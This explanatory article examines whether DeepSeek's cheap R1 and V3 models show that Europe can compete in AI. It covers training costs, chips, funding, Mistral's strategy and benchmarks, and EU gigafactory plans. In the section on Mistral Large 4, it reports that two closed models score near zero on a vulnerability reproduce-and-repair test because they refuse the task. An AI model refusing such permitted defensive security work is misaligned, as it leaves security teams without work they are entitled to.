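# DeepSeek and the argument that Europe can compete in AI

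## DeepSeek's January 2025 release and the first European reactions

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that matched a leading product of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone could download R1 for free, and press reports said it cost less than $6 million to train. Within days, a number of European founders and academics argued that if a little-known Chinese company could do this without Silicon Valley's money, then Europe, which has plenty of researchers but far less capital, could still compete. Others answered that Europe lacked the computing power and funds to take advantage of the opportunity. The disagreement has lasted, and much of it comes from people meaning different things by "compete".

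A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. A company makes a model through a *training run*, one long calculation that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The run uses *compute*, meaning processing power, mostly on specialised chips called GPUs. Running the finished model to answer users' requests (*inference*) also takes compute. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its leading models private and sells access to them. DeepSeek publishes its parameters, which makes R1 an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and adapt, even though the training data stay private. Many of the Europeans who welcomed R1 loosely called it "open source".

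### V3, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Most of the training behind R1 went into an earlier model, V3, a general-purpose language model that DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of one), so each step takes far less computation than the model's size suggests. The company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) rated it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models at the time.

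R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. For each question, the training software drew 16 answers from the model, checked the final results automatically, and adjusted the parameters to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely, so nobody had to write out the reasoning by hand. R1-Zero, a first version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek added several more rounds of training, partly on written examples, to make the output readable, and called the result R1.

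The licence mattered at least as much to Europe as the scores. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and expressly allowed *distillation*, the training of a smaller or newer model on the outputs of a stronger one. The company had already used distillation itself to retrain six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, and it gave those away too.

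Investors reacted a week later. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Nvidia's sales depend heavily on *hyperscalers*, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run huge cloud data centres. Investors feared that these customers would buy fewer chips if a good model needed only a few. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor expected the opposite, that the industry would want more compute. European software founders had welcomed the news about DeepSeek, but the selling also hit ASML, the Dutch company that supplies machines to chip factories and one of Europe's most valuable technology companies. Its shares fell nearly 8%, according to Fortune (2025).

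On 21 January, one day after R1 came out, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) presented a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States, $100 billion of it immediately. Barfield and Fichou (2025), reporting for the news agency AFP in *DeepSeek shock shows Europe not out of AI race*, wrote that sums on this scale showed how few European firms could find the resources to compete at the cutting edge. Stargate's planned spending was about 90,000 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, and the smaller figure seemed to offer European firms a way to compete again.

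But the two numbers measure different things. The Stargate figure is for a plan to build data centres that would train and run many models for years, while the $5.6 million is the notional rent on some chips for about two months.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours spent on V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text, took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips.

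That sum is for V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that the company was hiding a large number. DeepSeek later reported a cost of only $294,000 in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, again assuming $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
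|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The many people who gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1 were therefore citing the figure for V3, though the sum was very nearly right. The more serious problem is that the figure covers only the official training of V3. As DeepSeek's engineers stated openly, it excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which they tested designs and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips, which the calculation treats as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. V3 also uses a method from its predecessor,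 V2, that reduces the memory needed for inference. Patel and colleagues report that this method took a whole team several months to develop. They compared the $6 million headline to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the price of the product.

OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had breached OpenAI's terms of service by training on its models' outputs. If the allegation is right, OpenAI paid for some of the work behind R1's abilities, which is another missing cost. *DeepSeek*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that researchers who analysed R1 thought distillation, or training on another model's outputs, explained its abilities only in part, if at all.

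V3 was still cheap to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that comparable American models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's training run was cheaper, perhaps by a factor of several. Economists and sceptics later argued over whether this broke the trend in costs or followed it.

### DeepSeek's chips and the hedge fund behind them

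A company that wants to repeat what DeepSeek did needs more than the 2,048 chips used in V3's final training run. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. The V3 run would then have used about 4% of those chips. The estimate relies on their firm's own model of the chip market, which outsiders can't easily check, and DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent company, which also used them for trading. But even if the true number were a tenth of the estimate, DeepSeek would have had more than twice as many chips as the training run used.

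DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, also founded DeepSeek and runs it. A profile in Fortune (2025) dates High-Flyer's first purchases of Nvidia systems for AI to 2019; another in Fortune (2025), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Liang bought thousands of processors starting in 2021. The fund acquired about 10,000 A100s, one generation older than Hopper, before Washington restricted their sale to China. According to an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek was the only company outside China's technology giants with such a reserve. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model.

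That arrangement ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). That is about 1,300 times the famous $5.6 million. Liang personally supplied around 20 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A later round brought in nearly $16 billion, with Chinese state-backed institutions among the investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

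### What "Europe can compete" may mean

The sentence "Europe can compete in AI" covers at least three claims, and they call for very different resources.

- **The frontier claim:** a European company can train a frontier model, one that stands among the world's best when it comes out.
- **The close-behind claim:** a European company can train a model that trails the best by some months.
- **The products claim:** European companies can build good products on models that others have made.

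R1 is evidence for the close-behind claim. It matched OpenAI's o1, which dated from September 2024, and OpenAI had shown results for a stronger successor, o3, before R1 was released. A European company that copied everything about DeepSeek, including its chips, would therefore have arrived a few months behind the frontier. The products claim requires much less. A company that makes software for hospitals can download R1 whether it cost $6 million or $1.6 billion to produce. It needs the licence, some compute for inference and an idea that customers will pay for.

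Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, came closest to making the frontier claim. He told Barfield and Fichou that DeepSeek was "making a mockery" of the idea that the next step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, would take a trillion dollars. He argued that DeepSeek had made only a "small change in the recipe", that more such changes remained to be found, and that Europe had some of the world's strongest researchers to find them. He called it a "tragedy" that DeepSeek had not come from Europe, predicted "more than one DeepSeek", and said Europe did not need massive investment. His point about talent is fair, but his point about investment is harder to reconcile with the fact that High-Flyer's chips gave DeepSeek's researchers years of room to experiment.

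Nicolas Gaudemet, head of AI at the consulting firm Onepoint, argued that Europe could stay close behind because model makers such as France's Mistral could use DeepSeek's published models to train their own "and stay in the race". (Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thought DeepSeek had borrowed from Mistral.) Reusing published models is a good way to catch up, but it probably won't put a company ahead, since every competitor can download the same files. Gaudemet seemed aware of this, saying the Europeans would "have to be very good" now that China was competing as well. He also expected a price war.

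Nathalie Smuha, a professor at Leuven University, told Kroet and Khatsenkova in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe's AI innovators?* that developers could innovate without being the biggest. She said the American limits on chip exports showed that regulation need not hinder innovation. This example is weaker than it seems, because High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100 chips before the limits applied.

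Most of the other optimists were making the products claim, even when their words sounded grander. Laurent Daudet, chief executive of the French company LightOn, said that "to innovate, you don't need $500 billion", and that frugal models could perform just as well for business needs. But he also described what LightOn sells as the "chassis" around the "motor" of an AI model, meaning the secure, adaptable software that lets a business use one. Such a company benefits when models get cheaper. Andreas Cleve, who runs the Danish healthcare AI company Corti, told Semafor that DeepSeek's success "shows we're not in the final inning at all" (*European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up*, 2025). He argued that people fixated on the rivalry between America and China overlook Europe's part in specialised AI.

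Lucie-Aimée Kaffee leads EU policy at Hugging Face, the Franco-American company whose site hosts many open models. She wanted European developers to concentrate on efficient, trustworthy AI "tailored to diverse applications" instead of scale. Her position is closest to the products claim, though it leaves room for training small models. Kaffee also thought EU rules might help, since companies outside Europe could struggle to deploy their systems there. But Alexandra Ebert of the Austrian start-up MOSTLY AI warned that European firms building on R1 could also breach EU law, because nobody outside DeepSeek knew enough about its training data.

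The fullest statement came on 25 February from Gabriele Columbro of Linux Foundation Europe, which supports open-source software. In *Open Source AI*, Columbro (2025) argued that DeepSeek had relied on clever engineering with known techniques rather than a great algorithmic breakthrough, and that this shifted the competition from capital back to skill. He said Europe already had the developers and a long history of open collaboration, and could lead in open-source AI if it "doubled down". But he advised companies to build specialised models and applications for real problems and leave the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to others. As an example of a European model, he cited EuroLLM 9B, which covers all 24 official EU languages. It is useful but much smaller than DeepSeek's V3, with nine billion parameters to V3's 671 billion.

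Mahdi Yahya, the founder of Ori, a British company that rents out computing power for AI, was more skeptical. He told Semafor that the lesson about needing less compute was "completely overblown", because R1's style of training needs a lot of compute. Yahya had a commercial interest in saying so, and DeepSeek's later figures weaken his point about training, since R1's extra training took about 5% as many chip hours as training V3. But those figures count only successful runs, and the method worked because DeepSeek had V3 to build on.

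Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German company Aleph Alpha, accepted the products claim. He told AFP that he had long expected models like DeepSeek's to "become a commodity", and that Europeans had to offer something beyond "Hey, those guys also did an LLM" (a large language model, like V3 and R1). He proposed a "third way" for countries uneasy about depending on either America or China. Aleph Alpha had once been Germany's hope for a model maker of its own. It had already given up that effort, CSIS noted, and it quickly added DeepSeek's models to the services it sold to businesses. If Andrulis was right, cheap open models would help the Europeans who built on them and put pressure on the few who still trained their own.

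## Arthur Mensch's reading of DeepSeek and what Mistral did next

Mistral was the European company most exposed to that pressure. Former Meta and Google researchers founded it in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI*, and the Paris firm became known for publishing language models that anyone could download. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had good reason to worry about a Chinese rival that gave away a stronger model, but in public he sounded pleased. In February 2025 he called DeepSeek "the Mistral of China" and took R1 as a sign that Mistral's approach worked. "European players count", he told Loeve of Reuters that month, when investors reportedly valued Mistral at €5.8 billion.

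### The argument of February 2025

Mensch's reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Developers who publish their models learn from one another. Mistral had published since 2023, and DeepSeek built on what Mistral and others released.
2. The exchange works in both directions, so Mistral can use what DeepSeek has published.
3. No single company therefore has to pay for every advance itself.
4. Mistral sells to businesses, and serving them does not take $100 billion, the sum that OpenAI's Stargate project planned to spend immediately.

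PYMNTS's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch* reported that he returned to the second step on 7 March, saying that DeepSeek's model had added to a shared pool from which companies keep developing better versions. Two weeks later, in an interview with Goldman (2025) for *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, he also described DeepSeek as a competitor and presented open-source AI as Mistral's way of competing with it.

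The first three steps support the close-behind claim, as Gaudemet's similar argument did. The fourth supports the products claim, since a bank or a shipping company may care more about adapting a model to its own data than about having the best model. Nothing in the argument supports the frontier claim. Mensch still aimed higher than his argument supported. At the Paris AI summit that February, he said Mistral's goal was "to be a global market leader", while French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* noted "mounting skepticism" that Mistral could compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek.

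The first weak point is that the third step works only as long as other companies keep publishing, which Mistral can't control. The second is that a business able to run Mistral's model on its own machines can also run DeepSeek's, and R1 was free, so Mistral needed something to sell besides the model. Even Nicolas Granatino, who holds a personal stake in Mistral, has said that until fairly recently it was unclear how to make money from open-weight models.

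In the same week that Mensch commented on DeepSeek, Mistral announced that it would spend billions of euros on its own data centre. This was consistent with his remarks, since a few billion is still far less than $100 billion. But it showed that Mistral, Europe's leading model maker, did not take DeepSeek as evidence that $6 million was enough.

### Who borrowed from whom

The phrase "the Mistral of China" suggests that DeepSeek followed Mistral. Both companies build *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. V3 therefore uses only a small part of its parameters at a time.

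Mistral released the first widely used open mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, in December 2023. Each layer has eight experts, two of which process any given token. The design DeepSeek described in January 2024 had many more experts, each of them smaller, plus "shared" experts that process every token. DeepSeek probably took little of this from Mixtral, since a month is hardly long enough to design, train and write up a new kind of model. Both companies also drew on research that Google had published years before.

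There is better evidence that Mistral borrowed from DeepSeek than the reverse. Mistral trained Magistral, its first reasoning model, in 2025 using a version of DeepSeek's method of scoring each answer against the average of a group, and its engineers credited DeepSeek. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3*. Those numbers are so close to V3's 671 billion and 37 billion that Mistral may well have started from DeepSeek's published design, though similar sizes can't prove it.

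The company's newest model, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that it sends each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one. DeepSeek's V3 uses 8 of 256 plus a shared one. Mixtral had no shared expert, so in this respect Mistral's current flagship looks more like V3 than like Mistral's early work.

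DeepSeek published its methods for others to use, so none of this is improper. It also fits the second step of Mensch's argument very well, but it makes "the Mistral of China" a questionable account of who learned from whom.

### Selling independence, then selling capacity

In September 2025 ASML, whose shares had fallen after R1, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, twice its valuation seven months earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*.

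By January 2026, Mensch's main argument had become that Mistral's advantage was not being American. European businesses worried that an American supplier, or the American government, might cut off their access to AI. Mensch argued that running open-weight models on domestic infrastructure was one of the few ways to rule that out. Granatino said more bluntly that open source "takes leverage away" from the two leading countries.

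This changes what Mistral has to achieve. In February 2025 the argument was that a European company could make good models cheaply. If customers are paying for independence, the model only has to be good enough for their work, and being some months behind the Americans may not matter much. But selling independence does little to protect Mistral from Chinese open-weight models, because European companies can run those in Europe too.

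In July 2026 Mistral, which had stood for independence from America, signed a deal with Microsoft, an American hyperscaler. As part of a wider partnership, Microsoft announced a "multibillion-dollar" commitment to AI computing capacity in Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft is also building Mistral's latest models into its business products. Customers can run the models fully disconnected from the cloud, which partly addresses the worry about being cut off, although they would still be buying from Microsoft.

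Mistral announced its largest plan on 11 August in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The company said it would build up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. To help finance this, Mistral is selling "European Compute Units", which customers can later exchange for computing time in data centres it has yet to build. Stanciuc reports that customers commit for around five years with no early exit, and that almost none of the capacity existed in August.

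Five buyers had signed by then: ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consulting firm Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. As Stanciuc points out, ASML's order is weaker evidence of demand in the open market than an order from an unconnected company would be, because ASML is also a major investor in Mistral. The same may be true of the order from Caisse des Dépôts, since the French state has political reasons to want a national AI company. Still, the orders show that some large European companies will commit money for years to computing capacity under European control.

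In the same announcement, Mistral opened its platform to other companies' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can run it on the same infrastructure and with the same guarantees as Mistral's own models. Mistral presented this as giving customers more choice. It is also a clear example of the products claim, because a European company earns money from a model that a Chinese company trained and gave away.

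On 8 September Mistral raised another €3 billion. LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026) reported that the company described it as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) that the investors included Samsung and that the valuation passed €21 billion. The round was modest by industry standards. DeepSeek's first outside round, three months earlier, was about twice as large, and DeepSeek's next was larger still. Soufi (2026), in *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA*, compared Mistral to French art-house cinema taking on Hollywood with a much smaller budget.

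### A retreat from building models?

Critics saw this as a retreat from model building. They argued that Mistral was turning into a cloud provider and consultancy with a patriotic brand, and that by hosting GLM-5.2 it was admitting that its own models no longer sufficed. A fair amount of evidence supported this view in the summer of 2026. Mistral had shifted towards smaller, custom models for manufacturers, utilities and financial firms, and was sending engineers to work inside customers' organisations. Its general models had also fallen well behind. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, reports in *Mistral* that Medium 3.5, the best of Mistral's older models, scores just 5 points on its current index.

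Mistral replied that renting out computing capacity funds frontier research, and that a company that owns data centres can also use them to train its own models.

Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Mistral released as a preview on 6 October, is the best evidence for that reply because it shows that Mistral had not given up on large models. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The finished Large 4 scores 26 on the index where Medium 3.5 scores 5.

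The training took about two months, according to 商傳媒. That is roughly 5.5 million chip-hours, about twice what DeepSeek used for V3, and on much faster chips. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $27 million, or around 1% of what Mistral had raised in September. Like DeepSeek's famous cost figure, this covers only the training run. Still, it suggests that Mensch was right in February 2025 that a company can train a respectable large model for a tiny fraction of $100 billion. Most of Mistral's billions are going into other things, above all data centres.

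### Where Large 4 stands

Mensch said that Large 4 beat its Chinese counterparts on certain measures, especially in cybersecurity, and that this refuted the idea that Europe cannot compete in AI, 商傳媒 reported. When Mistral released the finished model's weights on 29 October, it was calling Large 4 the best open model built in the West and pitching it to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

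Mistral's own charts give a mixed picture. These are percentages from the company's release announcement, for Large 4 and three Chinese open-weight models:

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 41 | 40 | 31 | 21 |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51 | 36 | 57 | 41 |

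Mistral leads on both coding tests, but only by less than a point over DeepSeek on one and by one point over Z.ai on the other. The data company Surge ran blind comparisons in which graders preferred Large 4's code to DeepSeek's 56% and to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time. They preferred it to code from Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, only 22% of the time.

Mensch's point about cybersecurity holds for one test but not for the overall cyber index, where DeepSeek's model and one from Xiaomi both score higher than Mistral's. In that test, a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it. The preview of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Mistral itself explained that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Large 4 therefore has an advantage for a security team that needs the work done,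 but the scores are little evidence of which model is more capable.

The preview did less well on broader tests. In October it scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, placing 64th out of 225 models. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, as Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) likewise found it close to the large Chinese models but not competitive with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. LeMagIT's main complaint was the cost of running the model. The finished version partly fixed this, cutting the average cost of a task on the newer index from $4.21 to $2.06, according to Artificial Analysis.

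On 27 October Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers, which makes them harder for developers to prepare for. The preview of Mistral Large 4 dropped from 38 points to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French trade publication. Eleven other open models also lost 12 to 16 points. Open models may have been tuned more closely to the public tests, in which case the older scores made them look nearer to the frontier than they were.

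The gap can also be expressed in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes a model's score on another Artificial Analysis index, built for comparisons over time, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. These were the leaders on 3 December 2026:

| Model | Type | Score | Days behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | closed | 368 | 0 |
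| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | open-weight | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | open-weight | 323 | 177 |

Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, similarly finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. At Davos that month, Mensch called the idea that China lagged a "fairy tale" after Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had put China about six months behind, according to TahawulTech's *Mistral head suggests that China is not behind the West in AI*. China does lag on both measures, though by less than Hassabis said. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because laboratories can have stronger models they haven't released.

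Mistral is further behind than Moonshot, though its lag can only be estimated roughly. On the revised October index, the preview of Large 4 tied with Muse Spark Open, an open model from Meta. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, now leads all American open-weight models, including Meta's, so it has probably overtaken Large 4 too. If so, Mistral's claim to the best open model in the West lasted about a month, and closed models had reached Large 4's level by early June, more than 140 days before Mistral published the weights. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released it.

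## The Commission, the Paris summit and OpenEuroLLM

Officials welcomed DeepSeek as quickly as founders did. On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, told reporters in Brussels, "This shows that the race for AI is far from being over." Two weeks later France hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting of world leaders and technology executives in Paris. A French official who helped organise it told The Irish Times that some players wanted to spread the message that it was "game over", and that "the recent announcement and news in China shows this is not the case". At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron said the EU was "back in the race".

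DeepSeek nearly caught up with the leading American companies, which showed that many people had been wrong to assume they were too far ahead for anyone to catch. That is a fair answer to "game over", but it doesn't show that Europe in particular can do what a Chinese company did.

### Von der Leyen's speech in Paris

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe was late. She argued that the race had only just begun, that the frontier kept moving, and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". This is very close to what Regnier had said about DeepSeek, but von der Leyen never named the company. She also praised open source and wanted developers to compete on how innovative they are, "not just on their access to chips", which would also have suited a talk about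 R1.

She then turned from the frontier to adoption, which she said "should be Europe's focus" because important industries had barely begun to use AI and Europe had the industrial data and know-how to help them. She also warned against chasing other people's strengths. This is the products claim, which doesn't require a European DeepSeek.

But the biggest new project von der Leyen announced in the speech was the *AI Gigafactories*, very large computing centres "to train very large models". She compared them to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A company that adapts an existing model to spot faults in textiles has little use for such a centre. The gigafactories make more sense if Europe is also acting on the frontier claim, or at least the close-behind claim.

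She also described the existing *AI Factories*, smaller centres built around public supercomputers and open to researchers and companies. She said the EU had set up 12 of them in a few months and was investing €10 billion: "This is not a promise – it is happening right now." According to the Commission's later account, however, it had selected only seven hosts by then and chose six more in March. The €10 billion covered supercomputers as well as AI Factories, from 2021 to 2027.

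### Who was to pay

The summit produced several very large numbers, which overlap in confusing ways:

| Sum | Source of the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| €150 billion | Investors and companies, over five years | AI opportunities in Europe |
| €50 billion | The EU, at first from existing programmes | A "top up" to the €150 billion |
| €200 billion | The two sums above | InvestAI, the Commission's investment initiative |
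| €20 billion | Part of InvestAI | Gigafactories |
| €109 billion | Large parts of it private | Data centres and AI in France |

More than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, backed the €150 billion pledge. According to *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, international investors had "earmarked" this money for AI, which is much looser than committing it to particular projects. Macron announced France's €109 billion separately. Adding it to the €200 billion could count some money twice, since some of the same investors may be behind both.

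### The AI Continent Action Plan

Two months later the Commission turned the speech into a programme, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). Its main text never mentions DeepSeek, but here the Commission came closest to answering the question that DeepSeek had raised, which was why anyone should build enormous computing centres if a good model needs so few chips. The Commission granted that better training techniques and designs had made models more efficient, but maintained that the pursuit of frontier models "still requires vast amounts of computing and data capacity".

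They argued that models were moving from text to reasoning, images and independent action, and that the next generation might approach artificial general intelligence. Efficiency makes last year's best capabilities cheaper, while the leading companies spend their savings on developing more capable models. DeepSeek's own large funding rounds in 2026 fit this pattern.

According to the plan, the best AI Factories had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, and a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission expected gigafactories to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", a few hundred times as many as DeepSeek's V3.

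DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips for V3's final training run. Europe's most powerful AI Factory is built around JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the capacity of about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that size, JUPITER could in principle repeat the V3 run in about five days. In practice it would take longer, because training doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips, and JUPITER's many other users would have to wait. Europe's public sector already owns enough chips for one such run, but a shared public machine can't easily provide for the years of experiments that come before it.

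In *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) judged the plan unlikely to make the EU more competitive because it mostly repackaged earlier initiatives. PISM also pointed out that only about 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024 and that the Commission had set no numerical target for raising the share. The second criticism is more damaging, because von der Leyen had said that adoption should be Europe's focus and the plan does give a precise number for processors.

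### A late call for gigafactories

The Commission meant to open the official call for gigafactories in the last quarter of 2025. That September, von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the idea "overwhelming". But in December, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported a delay until the beginning of 2026. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, then planned for "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, seven months after the planned quarter ended.

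The project had grown in the meantime. In February 2025 the Commission wanted four gigafactories, in April up to five, and now up to seven, for about €30 billion. The requirement for each site had mostly shrunk, as EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) show:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
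| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the minimum at 100,000 chips for every site, but four of the seven need only 75,000. The tender counts chips in H100 equivalents, and a newer chip does the work of more than one H100, so a site can meet the target with fewer physical chips. A medium site in its first phase would be about as powerful as JUPITER is now.

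Only the first phase has firm funding. The EU will provide €1 billion for all seven sites, which the participating countries must at least match. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree on. So about €2 billion in public money is secured for a €30 billion project, and the Commission hopes private investors will supply €20 billion.

Companies must finance the gigafactories they build themselves, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more each. The EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory opens, but the EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If national governments contribute the same amount, public buyers would cover at most about a third of that cost, and the builders would have to find other customers for the rest.

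The governments want managed platforms for developing AI and ready-to-use AI services, in roughly equal parts, rather than bare chips. This suits universities and small companies that want to build on existing models. For a very large training run, the operator has to offer an undivided block of chips only "on a best-efforts basis", so a European laboratory that hoped to train a frontier model on public computing time would have no guarantee of getting enough of it at once.

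The deadline for bids, originally 12 November, has moved twice. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended it to 3 December after receiving no offers. The lack of offers may mean little, since bidders for contracts this large have good reason to wait until the last days. On 5 November, in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the four medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share. This second delay is more telling because it shows that governments, and not just investors, were still finding the money 21 months after the Paris speech.

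Bidding for the three large sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) scheduled the selection for early 2027 and a start within 18 months, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. The medium sites could easily open later. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres and released it before the EU had chosen any gigafactories.

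The AI Factories have gone better. The EU now has 19 of them and 13 smaller "antennas" that give companies remote access to a supercomputer. JUPITER is one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

### The dispute over sovereignty

By the time the call opened, the Commission was talking less about a race and more about dependence. According to its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80% of key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that access to gigafactory-scale computing was "a strategic necessity for Europe". Mensch's case for Mistral had changed in the same way over the same period.

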